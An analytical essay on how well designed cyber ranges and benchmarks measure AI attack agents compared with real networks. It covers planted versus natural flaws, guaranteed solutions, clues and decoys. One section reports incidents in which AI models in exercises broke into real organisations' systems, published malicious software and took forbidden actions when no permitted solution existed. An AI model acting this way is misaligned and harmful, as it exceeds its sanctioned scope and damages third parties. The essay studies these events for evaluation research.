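An attack graph shows which routes the recorded permissions allow, whether or not an intruder would notice them. Dunagan and colleagues acknowledge that their data may contain paths an attacker would not discover. AISI's exercise on its shared computing system, described in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, produced the five-step chain found for under £150. It is evidence about whether an attacker would find the routes that exist.

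For two weeks, AISI's engineering, security and cyber teams used several frontier models to look for misconfigurations in a staging copy of the platform where its researchers work. The copy was separate from the live platform and held no real data, but had the same defences. The simulated attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access to a virtual machine and aimed to gain further permissions, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials.

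The teams tried three methods. A coding agent reviewed the platform's source code, an autonomous agent ran against the staging system, and a security researcher worked with a model interactively, approving each action and pursuing the best leads by hand.

The code review produced the most reports rated "high" or "critical", but many of those ratings were wrong. An experienced engineer found that some of the reported problems were deliberate trade-offs and that safeguards elsewhere in the code already covered others. Sorting through the reports took so much expert time that code review, the easiest method to start, became the most labour-intensive.

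Both methods that acted on the running system found the chain, which relied on a mistake in how the platform isolated its environment and required no action by the victims. The whole project cost less than £1,000 in tokens, and every model found something worth fixing.

Nobody had planted this route or could tell the agent for certain that one existed. The case shows that a frontier model can find and complete a natural attack chain of several steps in a professionally run system. It is much weaker evidence of how often models would succeed, because AISI doesn't report the number of attempts or failures, and an organisation that searched its platform and found nothing would have less reason to publish. The goals were also broad. Any other researcher's data would count, whereas an agent on The Last Ones has to reach one particular database.

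The exercise may have been harder than a real attack in other ways. A staging copy reproduces configuration mistakes, but it probably contains fewer traces of daily work, such as the administrators' logins that an identity snowball attack depends on. The attacker also faced defences. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, but a more advanced one detected repeated attempts to use credentials and unexpected network traffic. A security team watching those alerts might have stopped the agent partway.

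AISI's engineers called the chain "comprehensible but unintuitive". They knew what each part of the platform was for, which may have made the path harder for them to see. An agent that simply tries what each new permission allows might not find it especially obscure, so the engineers' surprise is a poor measure of how difficult the chain was for the model.

### Open networks and closed ones

Measurements show that a network can be easy to attack even if nobody arranged it for an attacker, though this isn't true of every network. In the organisation that Dunagan and colleagues studied, almost any machine was a good place to start. Ngo cites an industry survey in which penetration testers fully compromised up to 82% of the networks they assessed. At the university, however, an intruder with a randomly chosen user's account would almost certainly have had no route to Domain Admins through the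 directory, and would have needed a software flaw or another account.

Surveys also show that organisations vary widely. *The 2026 Verizon DBIR Stopped Asking How Attackers Get In* (Fruge, 2026), an XM Cyber article, describes attack graphs that Verizon analysed for its 2026 report. In 16% of organisations, an attacker with low-level privileges had at least an 80% chance of reaching a key administrative account. XM Cyber's own 2024 figures show that the quarter of organisations with the worst security scores typically had six times as many exposures as the best quarter, and a ratio of choke points 23 times higher. Some of this difference results from the scoring method, because the scores depend partly on the number and complexity of attack paths. Even so, an average across real networks would describe neither group well.

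An agent also needs a different mix of skills in a network whose weaknesses accumulated naturally. Much of the difficulty of a long designed chain is in carrying out many steps in a row without losing track of the plan. In a company with thousands of exposures and a route three steps long, more of the difficulty is in picking out the few exposures that matter. An agent could be good at one and poor at the other, and its score on The Last Ones would not be enough to tell which.

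The paths through a real network also change over time. Some links exist only while a particular person is logged in, so Ngo models attacks in which the intruder keeps a foothold and moves on when the next link appears. A range, by contrast, starts every run in the same state. In a real office, an agent with a budget of a few hours might find no route on Tuesday, while an intruder willing to wait could have one by Friday, when the administrator logs in.

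## Whether a planted weakness resembles a natural one

A planted weakness may differ from a natural one even outside an attack chain. If agents find planted passwords and software flaws more easily than accidental ones, each step of a designed attack chain is easier than the matching step in a real company. Most of the controlled evidence comes from software testing, where researchers have planted hundreds of flaws to compare bug-finding tools.

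### How designers plant a weakness

One way to plant a weakness is to damage working code. If a program checks that visitors can open files in only one folder, the designers can delete the check. *AgentCyberRange*, which mixes 36 planted flaws with 74 real ones, does this to a file-reading function in the publishing software WordPress. Pewny and Holz's program *EvilCoder* automatically turns safe code into vulnerable code.

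Designers can also install an old version of a program with a publicly known flaw, as RangeFactory does. The flaw is natural, because the program's developers made it by mistake, and only its presence in this network is planned. Or they can change a setting, for example by giving all the surveyors' staff administrator rights on the file server. The setting works exactly as it would if an administrator had changed it by accident.

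Designers put a weakness where an agent can reach it, whereas a natural one may be in code that rarely runs. A planted weakness may also be easier to see. A planted password, for example, might be in the only document on a server that mentions a password, though the flaw in *AgentCyberRange* is something missing rather than something added. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), a benchmark whose flaws a language model inserts into code from GitHub, warns that the tested models might notice sudden changes in style.

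Natural flaws can be harder to trigger, too. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes one in Windows' networking code that an attacker can exploit only during a brief interval. Range designers have good reason to avoid such flaws, because a range has to work the same way in every run.

The last difference is how well known the flaw is. A model's training data may include descriptions of an old, well-known flaw, which would make it easier than a new flaw, planted or natural. Garg and Degiovanni (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities*, asked 14 language models, now several generations old, to repair 15 real flaws in Java programs and 41 planted variants. Each variant altered the official fix so that it no longer worked. The models repaired the real flaws more successfully, plausibly because those flaws and their fixes had been public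 for years. But 28 of the 41 variants derive from four of the real flaws. If those four are hard to repair, the models would do worse on the planted variants for that reason alone.

### Fuzzers and automatically planted bugs

In 2016, Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues published LAVA, a system that plants memory errors in programs automatically. *Chaff Bugs* (2018), a project built on LAVA, explains that LAVA follows ordinary input files through a program to find bytes that the program reads but barely uses. LAVA then adds code that saves those bytes and, later in the same run, compares them with a particular number. If they match, the program corrupts its own memory. Every planted bug comes with an input that triggers it, so researchers can confirm that the bug is there.

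LAVA therefore puts each bug on a route that an ordinary input already takes, behind a single comparison. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022), Bundt, Fasano and colleagues tested whether this makes the bugs unusually easy to find. They used eight fuzzers, tools that run a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes. The fuzzers ran on 20 targets for about 733,000 processor-hours. Most targets came from Rode0day, a bug-finding contest that used LAVA and some harder methods.

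Three of the programs also contained a total of 50 previously reported natural bugs. In these three programs, the fuzzers found 155 of the 204 planted bugs and none of the natural ones.

A bug's position seems to explain much of the gap. Of the 204 planted bugs, 172 were at most one step away from code that the fuzzers typically reached within an hour, while two natural bugs in file, a program that identifies file types, were at least two functions away from such code. The trigger also mattered. In one set of experiments, the fuzzer AFL found 15 of 861 planted bugs on its own, but 655 when Bundt and colleagues gave it a list of the constants in each program, which included the numbers that LAVA's comparisons tested for. Natural bugs seldom depend so directly on one number.

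However, the score of zero out of 50 exaggerates the difference. Most of the natural bugs are hard to notice without a memory-error detector, and the experiments ran without one. Another 17 bugs, all in the network tool tcpdump, needed command-line options that the experiments didn't use, so no fuzzer could have found them.

The comparison also has a selection effect. People had run fuzzers on the file utility for years, and its developers had presumably fixed most of the bugs they found. The natural bugs that remained were the ones fuzzers tend to miss, while the planted bugs were new and still included easy ones. A natural bug introduced last week might be no harder to find than a planted one.

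The zero is out of date as a measure of what tools can do. Bundt and colleagues already noted that improved fuzzers had occasionally found three of the four natural bugs in the `file` utility. *SoK* (2026, short for "systematization of knowledge"), a review of AI vulnerability research, concludes that AI agents could find, confirm and repair natural flaws in real software without human help even before the restricted frontier models of 2026.

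The size and direction of the gap also depend on the tool. *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (2019) reports a test of two programs that analyse code without running it. On 69 versions of the file utility, each with one LAVA bug, they produced many warnings but found none of the planted bugs, which most fuzzers could find within hours. Language models differ from both kinds of tool because they can read code as well as run it. *OpenAnt* (2026), which describes an AI system for finding flaws, cites earlier research in which detection accuracy was on average 10.5% higher on planted flaws than on real ones. This gap is much smaller than the fuzzers', and some of it may come from memorisation, since the standard collections of planted flaws have been public for years.

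### The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge

In August 2025, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, where seven teams' AI systems looked for planted and natural flaws in the same widely used open-source programs. The systems worked without human help for about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

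*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a review of the competition, reports that the organisers wrote most of the 63 planted flaws by hand. They modelled these on past flaws but made them new so that the language models couldn't have seen them in training. Eight of the 48 scored tasks contained no planted flaw. Teams had a reason to look for natural flaws, because these earned points too, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes a repair system for such competitions.

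The results below come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) and from Zhang and colleagues' later count of the natural flaws.

| | Planted flaws | Natural flaws, DARPA's count | Natural flaws, Zhang and colleagues' count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present in the programs | 63 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Found by at least one team | 54 | 18 | 25 |
| Repaired | 43 | 11 | 12 |

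The teams found 86% of the planted flaws, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. This number depends heavily on how hard the organisers chose to make the flaws. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers, with no language model, and found 34 of the 63. The organisers had deliberately made many of these easy to find because they wanted to test repair. A few planted flaws were back doors labelled with the word "flag", as in a capture-the-flag puzzle.

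The planted flaws were also surrounded by less code. In 32 of the tasks, the systems had to check a set of recent changes instead of a whole program. Sets with a planted flaw were between 163 and 1,407 lines long, while those without one ranged from about 3,200 lines to over a million. Finding a planted flaw in a few hundred lines is weak evidence that an agent would find an accidental one in a million lines.

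The share of found flaws that the teams repaired can be compared directly. It was 80% for planted flaws (43 of 54) and 48% for natural ones (12 of 25). This suggests that the natural flaws were harder to fix, although the numbers are small and the two groups of flaws came from different mixes of programs.

### Planted and past natural flaws in Microsoft's test

In May 2026, Microsoft published separate results for planted and natural flaws from tests of MDASH, a system of more than 100 specialised AI agents that search code for flaws. The first target was a practice program that Microsoft uses in job interviews and has never published, so models are unlikely to have seen it in training. MDASH found all 21 flaws planted in the program, with no false alarms.

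Microsoft then ran MDASH on old versions of two Windows components to see whether it would find flaws that the company had confirmed there over five years. It found 27 of 28 flaws in one component and all 7 in the other, so this test gives no sign that planted flaws are easier for a modern AI system to find.

But the natural flaws may have been unusually favourable to MDASH. Microsoft's developers designed the agents by studying past flaws and their repairs, and they wrote an add-on for the component with 28 flaws. Microsoft cautions that the result doesn't predict what share of future flaws MDASH will find. MDASH also helped find 16 new flaws in Windows, but Microsoft did not, and could not, give a success rate for them.

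Some developers test agents on both kinds of flaw together. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* reports that the company's security agent found 92% of "known and synthetically-introduced vulnerabilities" in its test. A reader can't tell from this single figure whether the agent missed mostly planted flaws, mostly natural ones or both equally.

### Why natural flaws have no find rate

A find rate is the number of flaws found divided by the number present. Designers know how many flaws they planted because they keep a list, but nobody knows how many natural flaws are present. *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark for agents that look for flaws, calls the full set of natural flaws "unknowable".

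Past cases, like those in Microsoft's test, provide the total needed to calculate a find rate. However, they include only flaws that somebody has already found, so the rate is probably too high for natural flaws in general. The number of flaws left out can be large. According to the 2026 review of AI vulnerability research, the number of newly disclosed flaws more than doubled that year, and reports of severe flaws that had survived for a decade or more in widely used code became several times more common. A find rate based on the flaws known a few years earlier would have left all of these out.

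Statisticians can estimate an unknown total from the overlap between two searches. Suppose one agent finds 20 natural flaws in a program, another finds 15, and 5 flaws appear in both sets. The second agent found a quarter of the first agent's flaws. If it also found a quarter of all the flaws, there are about 60 in total. But this works only if every flaw is equally easy to find. Both agents are likely to find the same easy flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low and each agent's estimated find rate too high.

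Another option is to report a count of natural bugs found instead of a rate. In one part of *SWE-Test*, agents have no set target and earn credit for how much additional code their inputs cause a program to run. While doing this, they confirmed 13 distinct bugs in 6 of 11 programs. This is evidence that the agents can find natural bugs, but it doesn't show how many they missed.

Natural flaws can also distort the score for planted ones. *Beyond Single Bugs* treats its code as free of flaws before any were planted, so the benchmark counts a correct report of a natural flaw as a false alarm. A model that is good at finding natural flaws could therefore get a worse score.

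### From bugs in programs to misconfigured networks

These findings apply only partly to networks, and the one about position probably applies best. LAVA plants bugs along a route a known input takes, and range designers plant weaknesses along a route they know an attacker can take. In both cases, the designers have to guarantee that the weakness works, which keeps it close to places the tool or agent will reach anyway.

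The finding about triggers applies less well to planted permissions and reused passwords, because they have no equivalent of the artificial comparison in front of a LAVA bug. If the surveyors' reception PC and backup server share a password, an intruder can use it in the same way whether a designer or a careless technician set it. The surroundings may differ, though. The script containing the maintenance password might be one of 200,000 files on a real file server, but one of 50 in a range.

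The selection effect may even be reversed in company networks. The natural bugs in Bundt and colleagues' study were hard to find partly because fuzzers had already searched the same programs for years. Many companies' networks have had no comparable search, so obvious permission mistakes can survive in them for years. An agent might find such a mistake more easily than a clue that an expert designer has carefully hidden. The software studies therefore don't show that natural misconfigurations are generally harder to find than planted ones.

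Some natural weaknesses are also easier to count in a network than in a program, because a company's directory records every permission, while nobody can list all the bugs in a program. Researchers like Dunagan and colleagues can therefore map permissions across a whole network. Testers could give an agent a copy of such a network and calculate what share of its natural permission mistakes the agent finds. The count would still leave out passwords in forgotten files and undiscovered software flaws.

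## Guaranteed solutions and clues that lead to the next step

Even if planted weaknesses were as hard to find as natural ones, an agent on a designed network would still have two advantages over an intruder in a real company. The network is certain to contain a complete attack route. The designers also placed the credentials and documents along that route for attackers to use, so following them usually leads to the next step.

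### When to stop searching

Suppose an agent searches the surveying firm's network and finds no route to the client records. Let q be the probability, before the search, that a route exists, and f the probability that the search would find it if it did. The search fails if a route exists and the agent misses it, which has probability q(1 − f), or if there is no route, which has probability 1 − q. After a failed search, the probability that a route exists is therefore

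q(1 − f) / (q(1 − f) + 1 − q).

With q = 0.3 and f = 0.5, this is 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. On a range, where q = 1, it stays at 1 however often the agent fails. The next table extends the example to repeated searches, assuming each new search is independent of the last and just as thorough.

| Failed searches so far | Chance that the real firm has a route | Chance that the next search succeeds, real firm | Chance that the next search succeeds, range |
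|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 15% | 50% |
| 1 | 18% | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| 3 | 5% | 3% | 50% |

The constant 50% is generous, because repeated failure may mean that the agent lacks a skill the route requires. On a range, however, this possible lack of skill is the only reason to stop early. A criminal who has searched one firm twice without success would often do better to try another, but a test with one network and a fixed budget doesn't offer that choice.

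*ExploitBench* (2026), which grades agents on a ladder of attack capabilities, found that some models lower their scores by quitting before they reach either the top of the ladder or the turn limit. It added a second version of the test that prompts the model to keep going, and reports those results separately because the prompts affect some models more than others. On a range, an agent that keeps going only uses more of its budget, but in a defended company it also gives the security team more to notice.

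The guarantee also changes how much effort an agent should put into a weak lead. Suppose an agent on a range has three leads left and knows that exactly one works. If it rules out two, the third must work, however unpromising it looks. In a real firm where each lead independently has a 10% chance of working, ruling out two leaves the third at 10%. An agent that reasoned as if it were on a range would use the rest of its budget on that third lead.

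An agent gets no credit on a range for correctly deciding that a network isn't worth more effort. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, make the related argument that tests with preset goals don't adequately reward exploration and setting priorities. They propose having agents report every flaw they find and lowering the score for false reports. However, their three test applications contain 20, 28 and 60 known flaws, so their trial doesn't show whether an agent can recognise a target with no flaws to find.

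### The value of a planted clue

In Skandylas and Asplund's lock-and-key procedure, the program hides a password because a lock requires it, so an agent that finds the password can infer that it opens something. Suppose the surveyors' range has one password stored on its file server, while the real firm's server has 40 passwords in old scripts, and only one of those passwords still leads towards the client records. A password found at random is certain to help on the range but has a 2.5% chance of helping in the firm.

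How much this affects the score depends on how long checking takes and how likely it is to expose the agent. Trying a password takes seconds, so an agent in an undefended network could try all 40 on a handful of machines and lose little time. If the network has defenders, the failed logins might alert them. A planted clue helps more when checking is slow, for instance when an agent has to spend an hour working out how an internal program functions before it can tell whether the program matters. If the range has only one such program, the agent can be fairly confident beforehand that it does.

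A planted clue also confirms the steps before it. Once the agent finds the maintenance password on the file server, it has good reason to think the file server is on the route and it can ignore the print server. In a real firm, a stored password is much weaker evidence that the server holding it is on a route that works.

### The RangeBench experiment

Jiang and colleagues measured how much an agent benefits from information about a network. They used RangeBench, the 1,148 ranges that RangeFactory had produced. Four models attacked every range once at each of three information levels, with a limit of 300 turns and one hour per run. At the lowest level, the agent got the address of the entry point and the final objective. The middle level added the network's topology, a map of how its parts connect. The highest level also named the services on the target machines, the publicly known flaw in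 each target and any credentials the attack required. No level included attack code or the procedures recorded while building the ranges.

| End-to-end success | Address and objective | Plus topology | Plus services, flaws and credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 15.4% | 20.1% | 55.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.8% | 14.9% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.1% | 11.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 4.5% | 6.6% | 23.5% |

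The map added 2 to 5 percentage points, and the details about services, flaws and credentials added 17 to 36. *AgentCyberRange* similarly found no gain from a map once the agent was inside the network.

Jiang and colleagues treat the 287 chains, not the 1,148 ranges, as independent observations because each chain appears at four network sizes. Their deliberately cautious 95% margin is 8 points either way for a success rate and 16 points for a difference between two conditions on the same chains. Unlike the gain from the map, the gain from the detailed information exceeds the 16-point margin for every model, though only narrowly for GPT-5.6-Luna.

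Jiang and colleagues' records of Kimi K3's runs show that the detailed information helped the model both to take over a first machine and to complete the chain afterwards. With only the address and objective, it took over at least one machine in 46% of runs and completed the chain in about a third of those. With the detailed information, those figures rose to 74% and about three quarters.

The next table gives results at the highest information level, first by how far the agents got and then by roughly how many machines and other nodes they could see. For three of the models, the figure for the second machine is calculated from their average progress.

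| Model | Reached first machine | Second | Third | About 7 nodes | 12 | 31 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 64.2% | 55.7% | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.9% | 50.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | about 50% | 41.2% | 46.1% | 42.8% | 39.4% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | about 45% | 36.2% | 40.9% | 37.6% | 34.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | about 31% | 23.5% | 29.0% | 25.8% | 22.5% | 19.2% |

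After Kimi K3 took over a machine, it failed to take over the next one about 13% of the time, at both the second and the third machine. GPT-5.6-Luna failed between a quarter and a third of the time at each. The experiment can't separate the difficulty of the later attacks from the difficulty of keeping a long attack organised. Jiang and colleagues say that separating the two would require runs that start from a standard foothold further in.

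GPT-5.6-Luna also stopped sooner than the other models. Its median run had 86 tool calls and lasted 27 minutes, compared with 138 to 152 calls and 45 to 49 minutes for the others. Every range had a route, so stopping early could only hurt its score. In a set of real networks where most had no route, stopping early would save money.

Each model's success rate was about 10 points lower on the largest networks than on the smallest. This difference is also within the 16-point margin, although all four models did worse with each increase in size. From the smallest networks to the largest, the median number of tool calls rose by 51–74% and the median time by 71–84%. The time limit probably accounts for part of the drop in success, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median run on the largest networks lasted about an hour. The background machines might matter more to an agent without detailed information,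 since these agents already knew which flaw was on which target and could ignore everything else.

All of this information was in the prompt, so RangeBench measures the value of information, not the effect of clues inside a network. A hint in the prompt is correct and available from the start, whereas an agent has to find a clue on a server, notice that it matters and connect it to the right machine. A clue also usually helps with only one step. Kimi K3's 40-point gain between the lowest and highest levels is therefore probably larger than the gain from a few well-placed documents. A direct test of clues would keep the route and the prompt the same and change only how many of the stored passwords and documents were useful.

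Jiang and colleagues also caution that prompts at the highest level name publicly known flaws, which the models may have read about in training. Part of the gain may come from models recalling how to attack those flaws. A model wouldn't get that advantage from a document in a real office that mentions an internal program.

### Training on solvable networks

An agent may learn during training to expect a solution. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and behaviour that earns a reward is strengthened. If every training network has a route to the objective and only reaching the objective earns a reward, training favours continuing over giving up, which never earns one. If nearly every password in those networks opens something, training also strengthens the habit of pursuing each one. An agent with these habits would do well on new ranges of the same kind, but could waste much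 of its budget in a real company's network.

Companies and researchers already produce training material of this kind. Dreadnode's *Worlds* generates simulated networks and provides attack paths sampled from them as training data. Jiang and colleagues collected 5,541 records of attacks on their ranges for possible use in training. About half of the attacks succeeded, and 30% made no progress. A model could learn from these failures, but every one happened on a network that had a route, so none shows an agent correctly concluding that there was nothing to find. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether training on the records improves an agent.

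An experiment with mathematics problems supports the argument about giving up. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) studied how often language models decline to answer problems that lack necessary information. Standard reinforcement learning could cut the rate of such refusals by more than 80%, and the models confidently invented answers instead. When 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, the models largely recovered the ability to decline, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. The improvement carried over to other kinds of mathematics and to factual questions.

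The same remedy may be harder to apply to networks. A careful reader can see that a mathematics problem is missing a number, but an agent can't tell that a network has no route without searching most of it. The trainers would also have to know that no route exists before rewarding the agent for saying so. If they were wrong, or the reward was too generous, they would teach the agent to give up on difficult networks.

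The mathematics experiment supports the idea that solvable ranges teach attack agents false confidence, but the effect has not been measured in those agents. To measure it, researchers could train some agents only on solvable networks and others on a mix of solvable and unsolvable ones, then test both groups on both kinds. Research on agents that defend networks suggests why tests outside the training environment are scarce. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) reports that most of the work it found on training defenders in simulators also tested them only there, often because the simulators were too abstract for the agents to move to a real network.

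Some training will probably also carry over well to real systems. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) cites interviews with professional testers who said they use knowledge from capture-the-flag exercises on real systems. It adds that over 90% of the thousand largest global companies use Active Directory, so the same mistakes recur across companies. This is good evidence that techniques transfer, at least for people. But an agent could learn a technique correctly on a range and still misjudge how often it will help on a real system.

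### Models that treat a network as an exercise

If a model recognises a network as a test, it can infer that a solution exists without being told. Several incidents in 2026 show models reasoning this way, including about systems outside any test. Anthropic analysed four incidents in capture-the-flag exercises, involving seven runs by four of its models. Each prompt said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open, and the models broke into real organisations' systems.

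In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 found a document about software that a user of the simulated target regularly installed. Anthropic thinks the document may have been part of the intended solution. The model acted on it by publishing malicious software in a real public repository, and 15 outside machines installed that software. Anthropic later replayed parts of the run and asked the model whether its actions could affect real people. In one reply, the model mistook several real public services for ones that the exercise's designers had built into a fake internet, and it took their presence as a strong hint about the intended path.

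The model kept this view despite the evidence. When Anthropic showed individual outputs from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems from the exercise network and the company had the same name as the fictional target. Irregular, which built the test, describes what appears to be the same case in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. It had chosen the fictional name without noticing that it matched a real domain. Irregular reports that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. The incidents are good evidence that models can mistake real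 systems for parts of an exercise, but they don't show that this happens often.

A third model, an internal research system, was still working when the test environment shut down its target after 24 hours. The exercise no longer had a solution, but the model kept looking for one. It concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the internet, mistook neighbouring machines for other contestants' targets and broke into some of them. It stopped after recognising the name of a real company.

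Anthropic replayed this run with an added instruction that let the model end the task, without penalty, if it gave a valid reason why a fault had made the task impossible. When replays started at the point where the target disappeared, the model ended the task within four turns every time. When they started later, as the model was considering whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns in 40% of replays. This is strong evidence that the model's persistence depended on its instructions and was not simply a fixed habit from training. If a range prompt sets an objective but gives the model no way to report that the objective is unreachable, the model may persist when it otherwise wouldn't.

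Anthropic also looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no definite cause. Biased reasoning appeared in records of reinforcement learning but didn't become more common as training went on. That counts against the simple explanation that training on exercises steadily teaches a model to assume that any task is an exercise, although Anthropic measured biased reasoning in general, not the expectation that a solution exists.

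None of this shows how much recognising a test changes a model's success rate. Anthropic came close to measuring this when it edited the evidence in the Mythos 5 run to make the internet look more real or more simulated. The edits changed what the model wrote about its surroundings but had little effect on how often it acted outside its intended environment. That rate stayed between 74% and 89% at one point in the run and near 45% at another. Only an explicit statement that a system was live on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the software by its original route. But the experiment counted harmful actions and did not compare the model's success rate on a network it believed to be real with its success rate in a test.

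### When no solution is within reach

Exercises without a permitted solution have led models to take harmful actions. Anthropic built a version of the Mythos 5 exercise whose only solution was outside the stated limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic acknowledges that its evaluation setup makes these rates hard to interpret.

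AISI's *Incident Report* describes similar behaviour in July 2026, when AISI ran seven models 122 times on two ranges with internet access switched on. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI had misconfigured the prompt in a number of runs, which led the agent to wrongly believe that no solution existed within the limits of the task. AISI sees good reason to think nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but says this doesn't fully explain the incident, because some agents behaved the same way despite having the instructions needed to solve the task as intended.

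Even in a closed range, an agent can attack unintended targets. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an attacking agent that couldn't reach its intended targets attacked the platform hosting the range and the defending agent's machine. Testers would miss this if they counted only successes against the original targets, but counting any compromise might give the attacker credit for breaking the test equipment.

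After its incident, AISI added checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. The checks are sensible, but they also strengthen the guarantee that a solution exists, which makes a range unlike a real network. Testers who want to include networks with no known route need tighter isolation, and probably an explicit way for the agent to stop.

### Whether strong agents need clues

A capable agent with a large budget might not need planted clues. It can read every document, try every password and test what each new permission allows, so a clue would save it time but wouldn't determine whether it succeeds. The best evidence for this comes from Zero Energy, the range without a deliberately planted route. According to AISI, GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, never did.

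The result shows that some agents can manage without a planted route, but it doesn't cleanly test whether they need clues. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A network without a planted route can also contain informative documents and working passwords, as any office does.

Models have become less dependent on another kind of help, special tools. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could make progress on four of nine simulated networks without the custom attack toolkit that earlier models had needed, but not on the other five. Models may also become less dependent on clues, but being able to carry out a step without special tools doesn't guarantee that an agent can choose the step without a clue.

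RangeBench gives little sign that stronger models rely less on information. With the detailed information, the weakest model had the largest relative gain, as its success rate rose about fivefold, while Kimi K3's rose less than fourfold but gained the most percentage points. Because a success rate can't rise above 100%, it is fairer to compare the odds (successes per failure), which rose about six- to sevenfold for all four models. But none of the four was among the models that solved Zero Energy, and each had only an hour, which is little time to work without hints.

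## Dead ends, decoys and harmless services

An agent without hints has to work out which machines and passwords are worth its time. Dead ends use up its budget and fill its context (the text a model can take into account at once) with irrelevant findings, and the agent can get stuck pursuing them. The damage depends largely on how soon the agent can tell that a lead is useless.

### Three kinds of unproductive lead

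Many decoys in ranges are inert, meaning they run software with no weakness to exploit. In the surveyors' range, an inert decoy might be a fully updated telephone server. An agent can check the server's version, find no known flaw and move on.

A honeypot is a monitored imitation of a vulnerable system, which defenders set up to attract attackers, study them and waste their time. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a honeypot for AI attackers that diverts a suspected intruder to an isolated copy of the service. The attack may work on the copy without reaching the real service, so an agent could wrongly report that it had compromised the real one.

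A natural dead end is a real system that gives an attacker access but leads no further. One example is the print server in the surveyors' accumulated network, which three of the firm's seven weaknesses lead to. Two of those three are stored passwords, which could make the print server look important. An agent that takes it over has to search its files and try its connections before concluding that it is useless.

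| | Inert decoy | Honeypot | Natural dead end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why it is there | A range's builders added it | A defender wants to catch or delay intruders | The business uses it |
| What an attacker gets | Nothing | Imitation access and the defender's attention | Real access to a machine |
| When an agent can usually tell | After a scan | After getting in, if at all | After getting in and searching for a way onward |

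### The cost of searching

Suppose a network contains N leads, of which m are useful, and an agent checks them in random order. The useful leads divide the N − m useless ones into m + 1 groups: those before the first useful lead, those between each pair of useful leads, and those after the last. On average these groups are the same size, so (N − m)/(m + 1) useless leads come before the first useful one. Its average position is therefore

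1 + (N − m)/(m + 1) = (N + 1)/(m + 1).

The next table compares two networks that each contain 10 useful leads, assuming that checking a lead takes 30 tool calls.

| | 20 leads | 200 leads |
|---|---|---|
| Average position of the first useful lead | 1.9 | 18.3 |
| Average number of tool calls to finish checking it | 57 | 548 |
| Chance of finding a useful lead within 500 calls | 100% | 57% |

The larger network has just as many openings for an attacker, but an agent with 500 calls would miss them all in 43% of runs. If the attack has several steps and each needs a similar search, the calls add up.

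Assuming that agents check leads in random order is pessimistic, because they can often rule out a lead without checking it fully. Suppose a one-call test correctly rejects 90% of useless leads and never rejects a useful one. In the network with 200 leads, the agent would need about 100 calls on average instead of 548. Such a test works well on inert decoys, but not on leads that look useful until the agent has gained access.

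Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, found that scanning a machine and skipping it because it had no promising flaw cost $0.002 to $0.003. Entering a honeypot cost an average of $0.50 more in model use if the agent had no rule for stopping. At those prices, skipping 1,000 machines would cost as much as entering four to six honeypots.

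The test network had eight honeypots and 12 vulnerable machines, and the agent ran on OpenAI's o3-mini with a total budget of $1 to $5. One honeypot could use up between a tenth and a half of that budget. Prices have changed and o3-mini is old, so the roughly 200-fold ratio is more informative than the dollar amounts. Xie and colleagues didn't test natural dead ends, but their cost is probably closer to a honeypot's, because an agent has to break in before it can learn that they lead nowhere.

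### Harmless services in the tests of 2025

*Shell or Nothing* (Mai, Chen and colleagues, September 2025) introduced TermiBench, a set of 510 machines that each run one vulnerable service. Thirty machines run nothing else. The others also run one, three, five or seven harmless services, with 120 machines at each level. Mai and colleagues chose the harmless services at random from 14 applications common on the internet. The agent starts with only the network's address range and has to gain remote control of the machine.

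Mai and colleagues tested all 30 machines without harmless services and 50 random machines from each of the other levels, for a total of 230. An agent had five attempts at each machine and passed if at least one succeeded. The table shows results for their own agent, TermiAgent, and for the older agent VulnBot, whose results combine four models.

| Harmless services | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
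| TermiAgent with GPT-5 | 30% | 42% | 42% | 34% | 46% |
| TermiAgent with DeepSeek-V3 | 57% | 62% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
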